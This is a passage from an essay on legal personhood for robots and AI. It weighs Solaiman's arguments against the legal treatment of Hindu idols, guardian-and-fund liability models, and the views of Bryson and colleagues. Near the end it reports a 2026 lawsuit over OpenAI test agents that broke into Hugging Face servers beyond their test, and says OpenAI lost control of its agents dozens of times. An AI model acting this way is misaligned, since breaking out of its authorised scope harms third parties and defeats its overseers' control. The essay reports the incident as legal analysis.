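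It is hard to see what putting the car's name there would achieve. Vladeck's reason is that the car would remain insured, but a law against running an uninsured car would serve the same purpose. He also points out that a claimant can sometimes sue an object without anyone treating it as a person. In a 1984 case about a robotic pitching machine, an American appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Vladeck notes that this is not quite accurate, because a robot is property, and lawyers can bring a claim against property through an action *in rem*.

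### The circular answer about idols

Solaiman grants that an idol, like a robot, is an object that people made and can destroy, but says that the idol differs "because of its being a juristic person". This assumes what he has to prove. Hallevy and Vladeck know that robots are not juristic persons today, and ask whether the law could make them so.

The same answer would once have excluded idols. Before any court had recognised an idol as an owner, a lawyer might have argued that idols should be able to own land because companies can. An opponent could have replied that companies, unlike idols, were juristic persons. That would have been correct about the law at the time, but it would not have been a reason to keep the law that way.

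Supporters of recent proposals for new legal persons also pay little attention to Solaiman's requirements. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) mentions a New Zealand bill to recognise whales as legal persons and a decision by a coalition of indigenous tribes to do the same for the Colorado River. The article discusses a book by the philosopher Lisa Siraganian, who tries to explain why groups with such different aims have all turned to legal personhood. Whether or not these proposals are wise, a river has no awareness of its duties, and its supporters do not need it to have any.

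Solaiman could have given a better reason for treating idols and robots differently. In the case of idols, donors had given land for worship without leaving it to any human owner, and the courts needed a way to protect it from dishonest managers. A robot normally has an owner, who can sue anyone who damages it and be sued if it harms someone. The Indian judges in the Ayodhya case wanted a practical reason before they would recognise a new legal person, and there is no such reason for an ordinary factory robot.

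This reason concerns what the law needs, though, not what robots can do, and it could stop applying. Suppose an engineer dies and leaves £1 million to keep a robot ferry carrying villagers across a river for free. There is now property with a lasting purpose, people who benefit, and a manager who might misuse the money. The ferry's position is much like an idol's. A court would probably use a trust, but it could not say that a ferry is incapable of having a guardian.

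### A robot with a fund and a guardian

Robots have owners, makers and operators who could act for them. A legislature could pass a statute modelled on the Hindu idol, requiring the owner or maker to pay money into a fund that belongs to the robot, much as a donor endows an idol. A human guardian, like an idol's shebait, would manage the fund, sign contracts and answer lawsuits in the robot's name. If the guardian's interests conflicted with the robot's, a court could appoint someone else to represent the robot, as the Privy Council required for the idol in *Mullick*.

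Under such a statute, the guardian would supply the awareness and choice that the robot lacks, and the fund would pay what the robot owes. If this is enough for an idol, Solaiman has no obvious ground for denying that it is enough for a robot. He can still object that the arrangement is pointless or harmful, but the robot would no longer be ineligible for legal personhood.

Ganguli similarly draws on Indian law, using the 2019 Ayodhya judgment to argue that AI should be a juridical person in patent law. The judges' remark that in theory anything can be a legal person supports his argument, but they also required a practical reason for granting personhood. Anyone who relies on the judgment therefore has to show what an AI system holding a patent could achieve that its owner holding the same patent could not. Even then, being a legal person in patent law would not automatically make an AI system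 one in accident cases.

### Who would pay

The best objection to the guardian-and-fund model is that it changes very little, because the owner or maker still pays, through the fund. The only obvious effect of calling the robot a person is to cap how much the owner or maker owes.

In a hypothetical example of how the cap works, a delivery robot injures a cyclist, who wins a $3 million claim. The table compares three arrangements, assuming the cyclist can claim only against the party named.

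| Who owes the money | Amount paid | Cyclist's unpaid loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| A company with $1 million in assets | $1 million | $2 million |
| A robot person with a fund of $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| The maker of a robot that is mere property, with $50 million in assets | $3 million | None |

The company's shareholders lose their investment, and whoever paid into the robot's fund loses that money. In both cases the cyclist bears the other $2 million. A robot with legal personhood is therefore no worse for the cyclist than a company with the same assets, and the law already allows such companies. If the robot is property, the maker bears the whole loss.

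The maker pays in full only because it is rich and legally liable. A maker with only $1 million would leave the cyclist with the same $2 million loss. If the law required proof of fault and nobody was at fault, the cyclist would get nothing, so a claim against a robot that had a fund would be better. A $3 million insurance policy would cover the whole claim in any of these cases, whether or not the robot was a legal person.

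The cap is also optional. A statute could leave the maker liable for whatever the robot's fund did not cover, just as a company and its managers can both be liable for the same wrong. The cyclist would collect $1 million from the fund and $2 million from the maker. Personhood might help a little in this case, because the maker's other creditors could not take the robot's fund if the maker went bankrupt. But an insurance policy or a trust would offer much the same protection without creating a new person.

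Solaiman's worry about liability is therefore justified if a statute replaces the maker's liability with a small fund, but much weaker if the statute adds the fund to the existing liability.

### Bryson, Diamantis and Grant

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016), an early supporter of Solaiman's paper, called it "brilliant" and credited it with showing why companies are legal persons while AI and chimpanzees are not. She had been arguing in public talks that AI cannot be a legal person because suffering makes no sense in a well-designed AI system. Solaiman does not list suffering as a requirement, but Bryson took from him the idea that a legal person must know its rights and be able to claim them.

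In 2017 Bryson wrote an article with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant took two conditions for legal personhood from Solaiman. A legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and it must be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans.

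They nevertheless disagree with his main claim. They think it "completely possible" to declare a machine a legal person, because legal personality is a fiction that a legal system can confer when this serves its purposes. The system can also confer some rights and duties without others. They oppose making robots legal persons because they think the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits.

One of those harms is that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. Their example is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and which tried to control the world tin market. It borrowed heavily and could not repay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Everyone knew which states were behind the Council, but when the creditors sued them, the House of Lords found no rule that made them pay its debts.

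A robot might be harder still, because once it is running there may be nobody directing it whom a court could find. If the law required its maker to give it money, the money could run out, and a court could not then usefully imprison the robot. The three authors concede that very careful planning might solve these problems. Their argument is easier to defend than Solaiman's because it allows for this possibility, and because they do not have to explain why a statue is eligible and a robot is not.

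### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Newer work also focuses more on how to design legal persons than on whether a machine qualifies. Banaś's account leaves more room for robots than Solaiman's, while *From Slaves to Synths?* is closer to Solaiman's. The A-corp that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose avoids the question of whether a machine qualifies, because the legal person is the company, not the AI systems running it.

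None of this requires courts to act first, and they probably will not. New York's judges told the supporters of captive animals to take their case to the legislature, and an AI system would be an even less familiar claimant.

Another option is to extend vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. A company that deployed an autonomous machine would pay for any harm the machine did while deployed. The machine would count as the company's agent without being a legal person. This would deal with many of the accidents that worried Vladeck, but it would not solve his problem about HAL, because employers can escape liability when an employee abandons the job and does something unrelated.

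### AI agents and the California lawsuit

Something like the HAL case happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The Californian broadcaster KQED explains that the test involved hacking, but nobody had told the agents to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

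Solaiman's premise that full autonomy is a long way off is now out of date for software agents. This most affects his finding that robots are "yet to be competent". A current AI system can read a contract and state what each side must do for the other, so it can answer Corbin's two questions better than a baby or a company could. Solaiman would want evidence that it is also aware of its rights and duties, but correct answers do not provide that evidence. His other arguments are less affected, because an agent can be highly autonomous and still be a product that somebody owns.

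The first major legal response was against the company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

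California alleges that OpenAI itself ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public, so the state does not have to show that the agents were following orders. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. If the court agrees, OpenAI will not be able to use the agents' independence as a defence, and that independence may even count against a company that knew about it and took too few precautions.

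This is good evidence for Solaiman's view that the law can pursue the people responsible without making machines legal persons. Robot personhood could have made the case harder. If each agent had been a legal person with its own small fund, OpenAI could have argued that the state should sue the 700 agents instead.

But the court has not yet decided the case, and the only defendants so far are two organisations, which are themselves juristic persons, and no individual human being. The suit also doesn't test Vladeck's hardest example, an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.

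The case also shows that fault-based liability is difficult in practice because the company usually holds the evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI is also accused of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, as reported by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Solaiman's proposal would work better if companies had to keep records of what their machines do and hand them over after an accident.

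Some legislatures, including those of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have ruled out AI personhood. The European Union has not created the electronic persons that its Parliament asked the Commission to consider in 2017.
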